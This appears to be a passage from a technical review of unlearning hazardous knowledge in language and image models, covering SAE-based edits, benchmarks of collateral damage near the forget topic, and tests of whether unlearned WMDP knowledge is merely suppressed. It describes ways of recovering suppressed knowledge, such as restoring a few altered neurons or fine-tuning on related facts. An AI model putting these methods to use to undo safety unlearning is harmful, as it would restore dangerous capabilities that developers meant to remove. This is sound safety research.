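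The successful methods' margins are too close to rank them, and each margin is the best of 20 or more trials. For the final evaluation, Zehavi and colleagues fixed the settings and repeated everything from fine-tuning onwards with five seeds. They then plotted model utility against the probability of the forgotten answers. Models edited with NMF or the standard SAE again lost much utility as forgetting increased, while the main SCALPEL versions lay on or near the best frontier over the useful range. RMU and Gradient Difference remained strong. SCALPEL's advantage over them is that it leaves the model's weights unchanged and lists the features it removes.

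Zehavi and colleagues compared the feature strengths of different tokens in the Qwen model, and the results support the explanation that training was the problem. With the standard SAE, tokens about one author were no more similar to each other than to background text, with a difference in cosine similarity of −0.01. The contrastive loss raised the difference to 0.27, and SCALPEL raised it to 0.43. However, SCALPEL's margins were no better than those of the plain contrastive SAE, even though it separated the tokens more and its top features were on average six times as selective.

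Since the edit stayed the same, the improvement must come from the dictionary, but it is less clear that sparsity contributed much. The contrastive loss uses labels for which author each text belongs to, and neither NMF nor the standard SAE uses such labels in training. The study does not include a difference of means computed separately for each author, which would use the labels without a dictionary.

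### One projection in two spaces

An experiment on image generators comes closer to that missing comparison. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that removes Stable Diffusion 1.4's ability to draw a given person while trying to leave similar people unaffected. For example, after the edit removes Barack Obama, the model should still be able to draw Joe Biden. The edit acts on layer 9 of the text encoder, which turns the prompt into activations.

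Let $z$ be a token's list of SAE feature strengths, $\mu_r$ the average list on prompts that do not name the target, and $d$ the unit vector from that average towards the average on prompts that do. The edit is

$$a = \max\big((z - \mu_r)\cdot d,\; 0\big), \qquad z' = z - s\,a\,d ,$$

with a strength $s$ between 0 and 1. Suppose $\mu_r = (1, 0)$, $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $z = (4, 4)$. Then $z - \mu_r = (3, 4)$, its component along $d$ is 5, and the full edit gives $z' = (4,4) - (3,4) = (1, 0)$, the retain average. A token with a negative component stays as it is. The edit thus brings the target down to the retain level instead of to zero and acts as its own gate. The SAE's dictionary then turns the change in $z$ into a change in the activation.

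The formula also works on raw activations, where it is a difference of means with a one-sided projection. Shivam and colleagues ran both versions with the same people, prompts, seeds and strengths.

| Measure | SAE space | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure of the target (higher is better) | 0.387 | 0.399 |
| Change in other images (lower is better) | 0.0065 | 0.0078 |
| Combined score, erasure minus change | 0.381 | 0.391 |
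| Face similarity kept for similar people (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.722 |

The raw version has the better combined score, but that score barely reflects damage because the amounts it subtracts for damage are so small. The face measure uses a face-recognition network to compare people's faces before and after the edit, and a score of 1 means no change. By this measure, the raw edit altered the faces of similar people almost twice as much as the other version did, with a loss of 0.278 compared with 0.152.

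This result favours the sparse version on the type of damage the method is meant to avoid. Both edits use the same strength $s$, but the raw version erased slightly more. Weakening the raw edit to equalize erasure would probably close only a small part of the face gap, since the difference in erasure is about 3%. Shivam and colleagues give no error margins for the comparison. Unlike the raw version, the sparse version builds its direction from only selected features (48 in the standard setting), and its advantage could come from discarding shared content in this way.

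### Features that detect better than they control

Other work on image generators distinguishes using a feature to find a concept from using it to change that concept. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) examined four existing SAE methods for erasing objects such as horses. These methods multiply the selected features by a negative number or add a negative multiple of their directions. With a typical multiplier, between 19% and 84% of the edited activation values fell outside the range the generator normally produces. Many of the images had large blank patches or other visible defects.

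As an alternative, Cassano and colleagues used the SAE only to mark the image patches where the selected features are strongly active. They then replaced each marked patch's activation with that of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same image, so every activation comes from the generator itself. The table shows three of the methods, all on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each cell gives the percentage with steering, then with replacement.

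| SAE method | Target object gone | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Images with defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2, 85.4 | 85.6, 81.1 | 74.1, 86.6 | 57.0, 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7, 91.4 | 91.4, 91.9 | 88.5, 98.0 | 49.8, 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1, 94.0 | 96.1, 96.1 | 95.6, 95.9 | 43.1, 22.5 |

Replacement gave cleaner images in every case and preserved artistic styles better, though with it two of the three methods erased slightly fewer objects. An AI model counted the defects, and the difference was even larger when 18 people checked 150 images. They saw defects in 91% of SAEmnesia's steered images and 10% of those made with replacement. On a fourth SAE, for the newer generator SDXL Turbo, the defect rate fell from 61% to 8%, but neither approach erased the target in more than 15% of images.

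The experiment shows that steering with SAE features in the usual way does harm that using them only for detection avoids. It does not show that a dense direction would do better in the same patches, since replacement uses no direction. The steering multipliers were also chosen using scores that ignore visible defects, which favors large multipliers. Replacing only the patches the detector marked reduced SAeUron's success rate to 49%, so Cassano and colleagues widened the marked area by one patch on every side.

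The language-model benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap for SAEs and other methods. It compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in text and of steering a model to write about them, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept.

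| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means beat SAE features on both detection and steering, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train an SAE. Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples brought detection close to the top but made steering slightly worse. The gap between detection and steering is even wider for the linear probe, a classifier trained to recognise the concept, which detects about as well as any method in the table but steers worse than the SAE features.

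So in dense methods too, a direction that detects a concept well can be poor at controlling it. Suppose a concept adds $(1,0)$ to an activation, while unrelated noise adds multiples of $(1,1)$. The best detector is $(1,-1)$, because its dot product is 1 with the concept and 0 with the noise. But adding $(1,-1)$ to an activation also changes the second coordinate, which the concept does not change. SAEs partly address this by using one vector to detect a feature and another, the dictionary direction, to write it. However, the dictionary direction is still trained for reconstruction rather than control.

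Wu and colleagues point out that poor automatic labels account for part of the SAEs' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed this up on the same benchmark with Gemma-2-9B. They matched features to tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and dropped features with little effect on the model's output. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. SAE steering scored close to the LoRA reference but below prompting.

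Their rule selects features by their effect on the output as well as by when they are active, which could explain why it helped with steering when labelled examples alone had not. But the test covers only concepts for which a well-matched SAE feature was found, whereas an unlearning request fixes the subject in advance. Steering also adds a concept instead of removing one, so neither study directly measures how well these directions would erase knowledge.

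### Concept removal with neurons and with SAE features

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs did well at removal. They applied the same edits to SAE features and to neurons (single coordinates of the activation) in Gemma-2-2B, aiming to stop the model from recognising one class, such as sports news, while it still recognised the others. They measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes.

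Their own edit, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), weakens a value according to how typical it is of the target. For a value $x$ of one neuron or feature and a target class $c$, it computes

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{\sum_{k} p(x \mid k)}, \qquad x' = (1 - \pi(x))\,x ,$$

and leaves values far from the target's usual range unchanged. If a value of 10 has density 0.06 under sports and 0.02 under each of three other topics, then $\pi$ is 0.5 and the edit reduces the value to 5. If the density is 0.06 under all four topics, $\pi$ is 0.25 and the value only falls to 7.5.

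Fereidouni and colleagues tested four SAEs on five datasets and measured selectivity by accuracy and by confidence, for 40 comparisons in total. APP was more selective on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of them, and AURA, an older partial edit, was more selective on SAE features in all 40. When they instead set the most active units to zero, editing SAE features was more selective in only 19. The advantage of SAE features therefore depends on an edit that treats different values of the same feature differently, which most clamping does not do.

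The side effects differed across the 38 wins. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose more with SAE features than with neurons in 14 of the 20 pairings of an SAE with a dataset. The largest and sparsest SAE allows a cleaner comparison. Each cell below gives APP's selectivity by accuracy and the rise in perplexity.

| Dataset | Neurons | Features of the sparsest SAE |
|---|---|---|
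| Parts of speech | 0.224, 0.571 | 0.302, 0.342 |
| News topics | 0.347, 0.394 | 0.601, 0.230 |
| Emotions | 0.051, 0.151 | 0.231, 0.075 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.113, 0.076 | 0.399, 0.114 |
| Named entities | 0.079, 0.201 | 0.507, 0.161 |

On four of the five datasets, editing this SAE gave more selective removal and less damage to text prediction than editing the neurons, so the SAE did better however the two measures are weighted. Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how far apart the classes are in each unit's values. Across models, this separation correlated at 0.77 with the selectivity of the partial edits, which offers a plausible explanation for the result.

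Single neurons are a weak baseline, however, because single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. The study does not test the difference of means, which did well in *AxBench*. It shows that SAE features are better units for this kind of edit than raw coordinates, but not whether they are better than a direction fitted to the same labels.

### Do sparse features add nothing, or did SAEs have the wrong training goal?

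In the three-seed test on LLaDA, Gaussian directions did as well as selected features, as expected if sparse features add nothing at equal retention. The run with the new SAE and the better preservation of similar faces in Stable Diffusion are evidence against that claim, although the first used a single seed and the second lacks error margins and exact matching. Together with Farrell and colleagues' result on Gemma-2-2B, they still make it unlikely that sparse features add nothing. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that when the training data or a gate already makes an edit selective, features from a standard SAE give no dependable improvement over directions that take almost no compute to find.

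The other explanation is that standard SAEs have the wrong training goal. If so, a better goal should help even when the edit stays the same, and on TOFU it helped a great deal. Results from image generators provide some independent support. SAEmnesia trains its SAE with concept labels and SAeUron does not, and when both use steering, SAEmnesia erases more objects and preserves more of everything else. Even with labels, steering left defects in about half of SAEmnesia's images. A better training goal can improve which features the edit selects, but the edit can still change them too much.

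A better training objective doesn't require sparsity either. In *AxBench*, ReFT-r1 is a single dense direction trained to both detect and steer, and it scored more than twice as high on steering as the difference of means. RMU, which trains the weights for the task and uses a random target, matched the contrastive SAEs on TOFU. Training for the task helps both sparse and dense methods, so the contrastive SAE's lead over a standard SAE is little evidence that it would beat a dense direction with the same advantages. Testing that would require training one dense direction per TOFU author on the same labels and rewritten texts, applying it only to tokens where its own strength is high, and comparing it with SCALPEL at equal model utility.

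## Damage that general capability tests miss

Comparing methods at equal utility works only if the utility score reflects the damage from unlearning, and an MMLU average often doesn't. An edit disturbs other knowledge to the extent that the knowledge shares directions with the target, so the damage is concentrated near the forget topic, where MMLU has few questions. Of its 14,042 questions, 144 are on college biology, 166 on virology and 100 on computer security, about 3% in total. If a model lost 50 points on computer security and none elsewhere, its average would fall by less than 0.4 points.

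### Subjects next to the target

Li and colleagues found this kind of damage in 2024 when they broke down RMU's MMLU score by subject. Their edited Zephyr model kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. They described this as unlearning too much and left more precise methods to later work.

Many later comparisons between sparse and dense methods could not have detected such a loss, because their retain questions came from unrelated subjects such as history and geography. CRISP's test on harmless questions from the same field was an exception.

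*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) reports subject scores for Llama-3.1-8B after 12 unlearning methods. The table shows the scores for four of these methods, in percent. ATU left the model practically unchanged, so its scores approximate those of the original model.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | College biology | Virology | Computer security | All of MMLU |
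|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 69.8 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 53.0 | 82 | 66.1 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 25.9 | 74.3 | 48.8 | 58 | 64.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 | 25.6 | 70.8 | 31.3 | 32 | 60.4 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 27.6 | 76.4 | 53.6 | 58 | 63.1 |

RMU lowered the model's overall MMLU score by 1.8 points but its computer security score by 24, a gap far too large to be sampling error. The drops in the two biology subjects are small enough to be chance. Adaptive RMU brought the computer security score close to that of random guessing and lowered virology by 22 points, while the overall score fell by less than 6. It also removed more of the targeted knowledge than RMU did, so these scores can't be used to rank the two methods.

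### TRIAGE

Most of the study concerns the model's weights rather than its answers. For each weight $\theta_i$, Ataee and Triantafillou square the gradient of the prediction loss $L$ and average it over the texts $x$ of a corpus:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

A large $F_i$ means the model's predictions on those texts are sensitive to weight $i$. The relative change in the whole list is $\|F - F'\| / \|F\|$, where $F$ is the list before unlearning and $F'$ is the list after. If two weights have sensitivities of 3 and 4 before unlearning and 3 and 3 afterwards, the list has changed by 1/5, or 20%.

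They compute this shift on three corpora: the forget texts, "adjacent" texts from the same field whose content the model should still know, and general text from Wikipedia. For WMDP, the adjacent texts cover general bioscience and programming. They use the three shifts to define four classes, applying the rules in the order below. The examples come from Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. DPO trains a model to prefer other answers.

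| Class | Rule | Example (forget, adjacent, general shift) |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Every shift is below 1.5% | RSV: 0.03%, 0.03%, 0.23% |
| Globally destructive | The general shift exceeds 1% and is at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two | Gradient ascent: 4.17%, 6.86%, 15.26% |
| Partially localized | The forget shift exceeds the adjacent shift | RMU: 7.05%, 6.04%, 0.24% |
| Collateral dominant | The adjacent shift is at least as large as the forget shift | DPO: 7.60%, 17.82%, 0.22% |

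DPO has its largest effect on texts in the middle corpus, which it should have left unchanged. Comparing only forget text with general text would make DPO look very precise.

The effect of such a shift on the model's knowledge is less clear. DPO lowered accuracy on the adjacent MMLU subjects by only 6.6% of its original level. Across the 12 methods, the gap between forget and adjacent shifts had almost no correlation with the corresponding gap in accuracy ($r = -0.13$). The questions may miss real damage, or the weights may have changed without consequence. Ataee and Triantafillou leave this open. The accuracy figures in that comparison are also weak evidence, because they come from samples of at most 40 adjacent questions. RMU lost 27.9% of its adjacent accuracy in those samples, but the loss is about 19% on the full subjects, weighted the same way and with ATU as the starting point.

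RMU was classified as partially localized on two Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B. Despite the different labels, it moved adjacent material about as much as its target on both Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr. On Llama-3.1-8B, the forget shift was one point larger than the adjacent shift, which had a confidence interval of ±1.2 points. On Zephyr, the forget shift was 22.1% and the adjacent shift was 22.6%.

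RMU did not make Qwen3-32B forget anything, probably because of the settings used. The model scored 83.0% on WMDP biology, up from 81.5% before unlearning. The study lists a single steering coefficient for RMU, 6.5, although the right value depends on the model. The results are good evidence that a method that is precise on one model may not be precise on another, but not that a well-tuned RMU would fail on Qwen.

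Unlearning was much more selective on MUSE-Books, where the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels. On Zephyr, RMU moved the forget text by 28.6% and the adjacent text by about 0.03%, which is the measurement floor. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO moved them by 13.3% and 0.03%, although on WMDP it had moved adjacent material twice as much as its target.

But the adjacent texts in MUSE-Books may be close to the novels only in subject. Ataee and Triantafillou identified the 10,000 weights of Llama-3.1-8B most sensitive to each corpus and measured the overlap between corpora. The adjacent texts shared 53.5% of their weights with the novels and 74.8% with general English. Even an imprecise update aimed at the novels' weights could therefore leave the adjacent texts undamaged, so the study treats a lack of damage here as weaker evidence than a lack of damage on WMDP. The forget shift also covers only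 part of the first book.

### Harmless questions in a hazardous context

Near-topic damage can affect questions on any subject if the prompt mentions the forget topic. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the performance that should survive "forget-adjacent utility". They measure it with three tests that place harmless questions in hazardous contexts without changing the correct answer. The first replaces an answer option in an MMLU question with a term from the forget topic, so that a question about what a keloid is includes "SARS-CoV-2" as an option. The second puts a complete WMDP question and answer before the MMLU question. The third, Bio-MNCP, adds only a label such as "biosecurity risk", for example to a question about accounting.

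In one example, a Zephyr model edited with RMU correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface mentioning a biosecurity review. Huu-Tien and colleagues had described this backdoor-like behaviour.

Retain-Anchored Attraction, or RA², is meant to prevent it by choosing a better destination for forget activations. The method stores 5,000 activations from ordinary text as anchors and finds the few nearest to each forget token (three for Zephyr). Training then turns the token's activation $h$ towards their weighted average. If $h$ and the anchors $r_j$ have length one and the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one, the forget loss is

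$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = 1 - h \cdot \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, r_j .$$

Nearer anchors get more weight. A second term keeps activations on retain data close to their original values one layer higher. Later layers should then receive activations close to those from ordinary text, instead of the arbitrary vector that RMU would give them.

Ling and colleagues compared the methods on Zephyr-7B at similar levels of forgetting and MMLU accuracy. RMU-LAT is RMU with adversarial training. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten seeds for the edited models.

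| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MMLU with a hazardous option | MMLU after a WMDP question | Bio-MNCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 26.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 28.7 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 29.2 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

RMU-LAT has the best MMLU score of the three edited models but the worst score on every test in context. After a WMDP question, it answers MMLU questions no better than chance. RA² keeps much more of its accuracy in that setting but still loses nearly 14 points. The single-run Bio-MNCP scores are all multiples of 1/64, so the test seems to have only 64 questions. That gives each score a standard error of about 6 points, so RA²'s lead on this test means little.

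The MMLU scores differ more on Qwen3-8B, where the original model scored 72.9%, RMU 57.3% and RA² 66.6%. When a WMDP question came first, the MMLU scores fell to 44.5% for RMU and 50.6% for RA². RA² forgot more of the biology than RMU and about as much of the cybersecurity, so greater damage does not explain its forgetting.

### Direction and strength

An update might preserve more only because it is weaker. To test this, Ling and colleagues kept the strength fixed and rotated the target away from the anchors. At 0°, training pulls a forget activation towards its anchors. At 90°, the target is perpendicular to them, and at 180°, training pushes the activation directly away from them.

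| Angle | WMDP average | MMLU | MMLU with a hazardous option | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30.6 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| 30° | 29.1 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 33.8 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 57.1 | 55.7 | 28.3 |
| 90° | 28.5 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| 120° | 27.8 | 57.3 | 32.4 | 25.2 |
| 180° | 29.3 | 57.2 | 24.9 | 25.9 |

MMLU accuracy varies by at most 0.6 points across the whole range, while accuracy with a hazardous option falls from 57% to chance. MMLU accuracy is slightly lower at 0° than at any other angle in the table. Anyone tuning the method on WMDP and MMLU alone would choose one of the most damaging directions.

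Forgetting is weakest at 0°, which could explain part of the difference. A run at −60°, on the other side of the anchors, helps to rule this out. Its WMDP average (30.9%) and MMLU score (56.7%) were nearly identical to those at 0°, but it scored only 34.6% after a WMDP question, 10 points lower than at 0°. So the direction matters even when forgetting and MMLU accuracy are nearly equal, although each angle was run only once.

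A separate sweep varied the strength along the two extreme directions. Pushing away from the anchors at a quarter of the largest strength brought accuracy after a WMDP question down to 26.7%. Pulling towards them did little at first. At half the largest strength, the WMDP average was still 49.7%, compared with 53.9% without a forget term.

### What it costs to keep adjacent knowledge

In the strength sweep, RA² also lost most of its lead on the hardest test, accuracy after a WMDP question, once it forgot nearly as much as RMU. In the ten-seed comparison, the WMDP average was 29.5% for RA² and 27.6% for RMU. At its highest strength, RA² reached 28.1%, but its accuracy after a WMDP question dropped from 44.6% to 32.6%, only 3 points above RMU's average. Its accuracy with a hazardous option held up better, at 54.7% against RMU's 52.6%. MMLU accuracy at that setting was still 56.1%, so a comparison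 matched only on MMLU would not reveal this tradeoff.

RA² also needs more computation than RMU. Its training took three times as long in the main experiment and 1.23 times as long when both methods used the same batch size and text length. RA² does not need the anchors after training.

RA² protects nearby facts less well than questions in context. On MUSE-Books, with the benchmark's own Llama-2-7B model, it lowered the retained-knowledge score from 66.9 to about 56, while a model retrained without the novels scored 69.1. RMU lowered the score to 53.2 in a run strong enough to reduce knowledge of the novels to the retrained model's level. A weaker RMU run kept the score at 64.9 but left most of that knowledge in place. TRIAGE found almost no shift in adjacent text on the same benchmark. The results don't contradict each other, because the models differ, but such a small shift doesn't prove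 that a model kept its nearby knowledge.

Ling and colleagues did not test gated methods such as the dynamic guardrails. A gate that counts active features over the whole input would probably open on a WMDP question followed by a harmless one, and the edit would then apply to both. These methods did very well on unrelated MMLU subjects, but those tests never paired a WMDP question with a harmless one.

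### Knowledge holes in phrasing

Texts can also resemble the forgotten data in form. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), You, Chen and colleagues unlearned 6,128 unsafe image-question pairs from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The retain set was an equal number of pairs from ScienceQA, a set of science questions. They then wrote requests on harmless subjects that follow phrasing patterns from the unsafe answers, such as giving a solution step by step or "fill A with B".

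The language model GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10. After RMU, the average rating was more than 79% lower than the original model's, or at most 2.1, while scores on three general image benchmarks fell only modestly. You et al. call such losses "knowledge holes", a term from earlier work on text-only models.

The choice of retain set may explain much of this damage. If nearly all step-by-step instructions in training are unsafe and nearly all retain examples are science questions, a model can satisfy the training objective by recognising the form of a request. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* raised the same concern about WMDP's training texts.

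You and colleagues propose a remedy called SPAR, which removes shared directions from the forget signal, as CIR does. Before computing the forget loss, SPAR filters out the strongest directions in the activations, on the assumption that they encode general patterns. It also trains the model on the forget texts with the content words masked and the image blank, which keeps the phrasing but removes the unsafe content. With SPAR, answer quality returned to over 98% of its original level, and the success rate of attacks on the unsafe content was 0%.

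### Side behaviours

Retention tests measure lost ability, but unlearning can also change how a model behaves. In *Beyond forgetting*, Huu-Tien and colleagues also measured how training with concept vectors affected tasks unrelated to the forget topic. They took each vector from a classifier that separates two kinds of prompt.

Unlearning with a vector for the change from negative to positive sentiment reduced the share of negative film reviews that Zephyr classified as negative from 82.5% to 43.9%, and raised the share it classified as positive from 13.3% to 44.9%. With a random vector, the model still classified 77.1% of the negative reviews correctly. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.4% to 54.8% with the sentiment vector, only a point more than with the random vector, so a reader could not infer the change in review classification from the MMLU score.

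The side effect can also be beneficial. On TruthfulQA, adding a truthfulness vector raised the share of questions for which Zephyr picked the single true answer from 39.0% to 44.9%, while a random vector gave 38.4%. Training the model to remove the truthfulness component lowered the share to 26.1%. A meaningful target thus gives the developer some control over the edited model, but also a new way to cause harm that neither WMDP nor MMLU measures. Standard RMU carries less of this risk because its target is random.

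### Is the nearby loss intended?

A defender of these methods can reply that some of this loss is intended. The facts that help someone make a virus more dangerous overlap with those a vaccine researcher needs, so removing the first must also remove some of the second. He et al. proved a version of this for concept erasure, and WMDP consists of questions on precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it. A drop in MMLU virology scores may therefore count partly as intended forgetting.

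The reply is sound for questions whose answers the developer wants removed. It does not apply to the chlorophyll question, the accounting question with a biosecurity label, the harmless step-by-step instructions or the film reviews. The developer did not want to remove those abilities, and they don't overlap with the targeted content in a way that makes losing them necessary.

Ataee and Triantafillou offer a workable rule for the disputed cases. No item in the adjacent set may require information that the model was asked to forget. If an item does, a lower score on it is correct behaviour. People have to apply this rule when they build the test, because measuring the model can't show what the request covered. A developer who is content to lose virology should therefore add it to the forget set in advance. Every method then gets credit for removing it, and nobody can later claim that an unexpected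 loss was intended.

### How to draw the retain set

Once specialists have set that boundary, the retain set should cover the different ways a harmless text can be close to the target. It needs questions from neighbouring subjects, harmless requests phrased like the forget texts, and ordinary questions asked in a context that mentions the topic. Each question of the last kind should also appear without the context, and the original model should answer both versions. Zephyr lost about 2 points to the WMDP preface before any unlearning, so that loss should not be attributed to the unlearning method.

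These questions can reveal damage only if the original model scores well above chance on them. Zephyr scored 52.5% on the adjacent biology sample in TRIAGE, so its score could fall only 27.5 points before reaching chance. On a test it could answer almost perfectly, the score could fall more than 70 points. Checks like the one on shared sensitive weights can show whether the adjacent texts are close to the target inside the model as well as in subject.

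Near-topic test sets also need to be much larger than they usually are. If two models score around 60% and their errors are independent, measuring the difference to within 3 points takes about 2,000 questions. The three MMLU subjects near biosecurity and cybersecurity have 410 questions in total, which gives a margin of nearly 7 points. Comparing the models question by question narrows the margin, but rarely enough to rank two good methods on the 100 questions in computer security.

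As in any retention test, these questions should be kept out of training and tuning, and every method should use the same retain texts. Adjacent and general scores should be reported separately, because a pooled average would again hide the results on the smaller adjacent set. Comparisons that match methods on retention should match both the adjacent score and MMLU, because Zephyr's MMLU score was almost the same whether it could still answer harmless questions closely related to hazardous ones or could only guess.

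## Looking inside unlearned models: is the knowledge gone?

A better retain set shows more of an edit's accidental damage, but it cannot show whether the edit removed the knowledge it targeted. A model that falls to 25% on WMDP may have lost the hazardous facts (removal), or it may still hold them but fail to use them to answer (suppression). The forget score is the same in both cases.

Run-time edits leave the knowledge in the weights, so the open question concerns RMU, CRISP and the other methods that train the weights.

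### What would count as removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but general knowledge does not help anyone choose between the two years. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights that training produces and $U$ the unlearning method. The method removes the fact if and only if

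$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0 ,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organization had begun in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would show no predictable difference. Someone with full access to those weights could do no better than toss a coin.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, because that would require training the model many times with different answers in the data. Researchers instead look for signs that the knowledge survives, but most of those signs have another possible explanation.

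| Test of the unlearned model | Sign of suppression | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answers in another way | The right answer still ranks first | Chance, or clues in the wording of the options |
| Train on the forgotten facts | The score recovers quickly | The training taught the facts again |
| Train on some forgotten facts and test others | The score on the other facts recovers | The two groups of facts overlap |
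| Put back selected parts of the original model | Lost answers return | The parts brought the knowledge with them |
| Compare activations with those of retrained models | The activations differ | The edit did unrelated damage |

For every test in the table, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because when a test finds nothing, the knowledge may be gone or the test may have been too weak to detect it.

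### Two ways of hiding an answer

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) of the Anthropic Fellows Program examined unlearned models that other groups had released. According to the news site Infobae, they studied 23 models using WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The models seemed to have forgotten on the standard test, since their accuracy had dropped towards chance while their general performance held up.

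Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model assigns to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. A model without the knowledge would rank the correct text first about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more often if the wording gave clues. Clues alone are unlikely to lift so many models above half. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or may retain it in a form this score does not detect.

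The researchers traced the failures to individual neurons in the MLPs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation $a$:

$$x' = x + a\,w .$$

Infobae reports that in the models with the best scores on the standard test, certain neurons respond to cybersecurity text 20 to 100 times more strongly than before unlearning, but still respond weakly to other text. After a 50-fold increase, a neuron that used to add the vector $0.1\,w$ would add $5\,w$. The extra vectors disrupt how the model calculates its answer without erasing the model's knowledge, much as *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* argued for RMU in 2024.

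Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) or TAR (a method meant to resist tampering) fail in another way. They seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the final layer. These methods also damage how the models process text on other subjects.

In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons to their original state recovered lost answers. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough for a partial recovery.

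The control with random neurons shows that the recovery depends on which neurons the researchers restore. Most of the recovered knowledge probably survived in the neurons they did not restore, rather than coming back with the restored ones, because a few dozen neurons are unlikely to store the answers to so many questions. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get even one fact wrong.

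That spread also makes knowledge hard to remove cleanly. Neurons that help recall one fact generally also represent related concepts, so deleting them would harm other knowledge. Shone and Dunlap suspect that, for this reason, a method that truly erased the hazardous information might do worse on today's tests.

The figure of 14 in 23 applies only to these public models, none of which is a commercial Claude model. The study did not test whether the surviving knowledge would help anyone carry out an attack. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), published a week later, likewise found that models that appear to have forgotten information on standard tests can still produce it when researchers change the questions or use strategic prompts.

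### Training on some facts and testing others

If an unlearned model answers correctly after being trained on the forgotten facts, the training may have uncovered the facts or taught them again. Deeb and Roger designed their 2024 test to separate these explanations. They split the forgotten facts into two groups that do not imply each other, trained the unlearned model on one group and measured its accuracy on the other. The year of one historical event does not reveal the year of another, so any knowledge of the second group must already have been in the weights.

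They used four kinds of facts: the years of major twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap, and invented birthdays. Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model unlearned the facts through RMU, Gradient Difference or training on random wrong answers, and the main comparison allowed each method to cost at most 5% of the retain accuracy. The result is a recovery rate,

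$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the second group}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the second group}} ,$$

with both accuracies taken after the same training on the first group.

For the three kinds of facts that the model had learned in its main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This figure slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 57.2%. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, the unlearned model has then recovered about 80% of the original's knowledge.

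Even when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25%, the test recovered much of the model's knowledge of historical dates. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why RMU failed to remove the dates.

They also checked the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the first half unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays had dropped to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%, so the test can detect hidden knowledge of at least this kind.

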